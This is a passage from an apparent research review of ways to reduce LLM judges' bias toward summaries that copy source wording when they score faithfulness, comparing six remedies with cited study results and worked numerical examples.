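The third part includes giving each judge a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone. This should stop a judge from rewarding copied text for its polish, but a judge that scores only accuracy could still treat words shared with the source as evidence that the source supports the summary.

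### Six possible remedies

Nobody appears to have tested any of these six remedies against source-wording bias in an LLM judge:

| Remedy | Mistake it might reduce | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that allow paraphrase | Rejecting a faithful paraphrase | Tests on other false alarms |
| Quoted evidence for each claim | Both false alarms and false passes | Tests on other false alarms |
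| Comparison with a minimally changed version | Passing an altered copy | A few examples, and experiments in training summarizers |
| Several judges or metrics | Mistakes that the judges don't share | Tests on other errors |
| Coverage reported beside scores | Overrating systems that copy more | Comparisons of older summarizers |
| Expert review of operative terms | Missing a small change that matters | None for this bias |

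Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto came closest to a direct test when they trained a metric to ignore density, which improved its rankings. But an evaluator who can only prompt a commercial LLM can't retrain it this way.

### Instructions that allow paraphrase

In the study by Han and colleagues, the judge's stated reason for marking down reasonable interpretations was often that they introduced information "not explicitly stated". To address this, an evaluator could instruct the judge to accept any statement whose meaning the source supports, whatever its wording.

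Looser instructions seem to have reduced false alarms in a large commercial system. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company softened the judges' instructions, chose a suitable model for each judge, and counted a failure only if every repeated run flagged it. These changes removed 99% of confirmed false alarms, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges still caught every case in a set of egregious failures.

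Russell's abstract reports only the combined effect of the three changes, so we can't tell how much the instructions contributed. The judges also assessed qualities such as safety and teaching value. An egregious failure is easier to catch than a small error such as omitting the word "written", and softer instructions could make a judge miss more small errors.

The four-summary test can detect when reducing the bias also makes the judge less sensitive to faithfulness. Suppose new instructions raise the average score for faithful paraphrases from 4.2 to 4.7 and for unfaithful ones from 2.4 to 3.3, while the scores for close wording stay the same. The wording effect falls from 0.9 to 0.2, but the faithfulness effect also falls, from 1.5 to 1.3, so the judge is less biased but slightly worse at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

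Precise instructions may be safer than lenient ones. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of requirements for answers to questions, the list accounted for 3.59 fewer false complaints per correct answer. But more detail isn't always better. In a test of whether models had followed instructions, a list of 25 error types increased the share of errors the judge found by 7.7 percentage points but raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

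Results for one judge may not apply to another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) compared nine ways of reducing bias on five judge models. The most effective raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the benchmark by 11.5 percentage points, whereas the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not statistically significant. The biases tested included preferences for length, position and formatting, but not for source wording.

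### Quoted evidence for each claim

A judge that has to quote the source can't rely only on a general impression of similarity. For the summary about "spoken consent", it would have to quote the words "written consent" and would then have both phrases to compare.

Kumar and colleagues tested part of this idea on 166 answers to questions from RAGTruth. They numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite a sentence for every error it reported. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, while the share of real errors the judge found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The effect is modest and comes from a single run with one judge.

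Their rule applied to complaints, so it mainly guards against false alarms. To catch altered copies, the judge would also need to quote support for the claims it accepts. The rule also works better for contradictions than for additions, because the judge can't quote a sentence to show that the source lacks something.

The quotation must come from the source itself. When Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate the source before judging news summaries, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most restatements were largely faithful. Showing the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim worked better. It found 90.8% of the errors in the answers, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source, and false complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer.

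The same study shows how badly a claim checker can handle rewording. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small entailment model, which links each claim to evidence in the source. On 390 answers and other texts from RAGTruth, it found about as many errors as the LLM judge (92.7% against 91.5%) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on news summaries from HaluEval, it flagged 92% of those labeled correct. The researchers attribute this to the entailment model treating paraphrases as unsupported. Some of the summaries labeled correct do contain errors, but too few to explain a rate that high.

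### Comparison with a minimally changed version

Comparing two nearly identical versions of a summary directs the judge to the words that differ. For example, ChatGPT detected the missing "half of" in the Radio Rentals summary once a correct sentence appeared beside the faulty one. Such versions copy about equally from the source, and if the evaluator matches their copying density, a preference for copying can't settle the choice.

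The second text has to be a version of the same summary. Giving the judge an independently written reference summary can make it much worse, as Kumar and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 632 sentences from FRANK:

| Shown to the judge | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

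Two further runs gave almost the same balanced accuracy for the second row. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because a summary is easier to compare with a reference than with a whole article. A faithful sentence about something the reference omits would then look unsupported. A reference helped on questions with a single correct answer. Fang and colleagues also advise against relying on simple comparisons for summaries, because their judges struggled even when the human and LLM versions had limited overlap.

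An evaluator with a new summary doesn't have a corrected version to compare it with. A second model could write the closest version that the source clearly supports, and the judge could then decide whether the difference matters. This method is plausible but untested, and the second model might change a good paraphrase back to the source's wording.

There is indirect support for minimal pairs from the training of summarizers. In May 2026, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had models write two summaries of each source, used automatic metrics to choose the more faithful one, and trained the models to prefer it. For BART on XSum, pairs with very similar wording worked best:

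| Similarity of the two summaries | AlignScore after training |
|---|---|
| 94.0 | 86.6 |
| 82.6 | 86.1 |
| 34.9 | 72.0 |

BART scored 61.9 before this training. The method improves a summarizer, not a judge, and the size of the gain is uncertain because Ye and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly with AlignScore and FactCC. Both metrics can favour copied wording, so part of the gain may come from BART copying more.

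### Several judges or metrics

Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Averaging the scores of three judges whose wording effects are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 still leaves an effect of 0.9, however many texts they score.

Voting rules also trade one kind of mistake for another. Suppose each of three judges rejects 30% of faithful paraphrases and catches 70% of altered copies, and the evaluator rejects a summary only when all three judges reject it. If their mistakes are independent, the panel will reject 0.3³ = 2.7% of the paraphrases but catch only 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the altered copies. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the panel will perform the same as one judge and cost three times as much.

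*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Two accurate judges will also agree with each other, so it would help to run the four-summary test on each judge for source-wording bias before reducing any judge's weight.

Ye and colleagues combined two metrics that need little compute: SBERTScore, which compares the meanings of sentences, and the entailment metric SummaC-Conv. They kept a pair of summaries only if both metrics scored the same one higher, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. For BART on XSum, using both metrics without this filter gave an AlignScore of 78.5, slightly below the 79.7 from SummaC-Conv alone. The filter raised it to 86.6. Filtering didn't help in every setting, but it sometimes works much better than just adding a second metric.

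The filter can't remove a bias that both metrics share. If both give a higher score to the summary that copies more from the source, they agree, and the pair stays in the training data. Using very similar pairs limits this problem, since the two summaries usually copy about the same amount.

A small set of human labels may be more useful than extra judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a correction based on how often each judge accepts valid outputs and rejects invalid ones. With five human-labelled datasets, the correction cut the largest error in the estimates to 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model panel. To adapt it to source-wording bias, an evaluator would have to measure those rates separately for summaries that stay close to the source's wording and those that don't.

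### Coverage beside the score

Coverage is easy to report because a short program can calculate it. Reporting it doesn't change a judge's verdicts, but it lets readers see when two systems copy very different amounts. Ladhak and colleagues' comparison at equal extractiveness is a more thorough version of the same idea.

An evaluator can use the four-summary test to estimate how much of a difference in scores the bias might explain. In the lease example, faithful summaries gained 0.6 points as coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.92, or 0.8 points per unit of coverage. Suppose system A averages 4.5 with a coverage of 0.9, and system B averages 4.3 with a coverage of 0.6. At that rate, the extra copying would add 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points to A's average, more than its 0.2-point lead. This is a reason to have people compare the two systems, but it doesn't prove that B is better, because the calculation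 assumes that the effect grows at a constant rate with coverage.

Coverage is even more useful when a summarizer revises its work in response to the judge. A judge that rejects paraphrases could push the summaries back toward the source's wording, raising their scores with each round. This effect is untested for summaries, but Kumar and colleagues found that repeated bad feedback made results worse in another task. Models revised texts that had to meet a set of requirements, using feedback from a judge that wasn't given those requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round and 68% after three. Many of the requirements the models broke were ones the judge had wrongly reported as unmet. If coverage rises from round to round while experts see no improvement in faithfulness, the evaluator should suspect that the judge is favoring source wording.

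### Expert review of operative terms

When one word can change a legal right or a drug dose, an evaluator can leave less of the decision to the LLM judge. Before scoring, experts list the terms that matter in that kind of document, such as "may", "unless", "written", negations, numbers with their units, and defined terms. A program then marks each place where the summary changes or drops one of these terms, and an expert checks only those places.

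In the lease example, the program would mark "spoken" in both unfaithful summaries. It would also mark "in writing" in the faithful paraphrase, but a lawyer could approve that phrase in seconds. The check doesn't depend on how much of the rest of the summary is copied, so an altered copy gets no benefit from its other 11 words.

A plain-language summary changes so many terms that an expert might have to read nearly all of it. The list can also be incomplete, so the expert should check a random sample of unmarked summaries too. Experts may also disagree, as the two attorneys who labelled summaries of US bills did. They will probably agree more easily on a narrow question, such as whether "in writing" means the same as "written" in this lease, than on whether a whole summary is faithful, but this needs testing.
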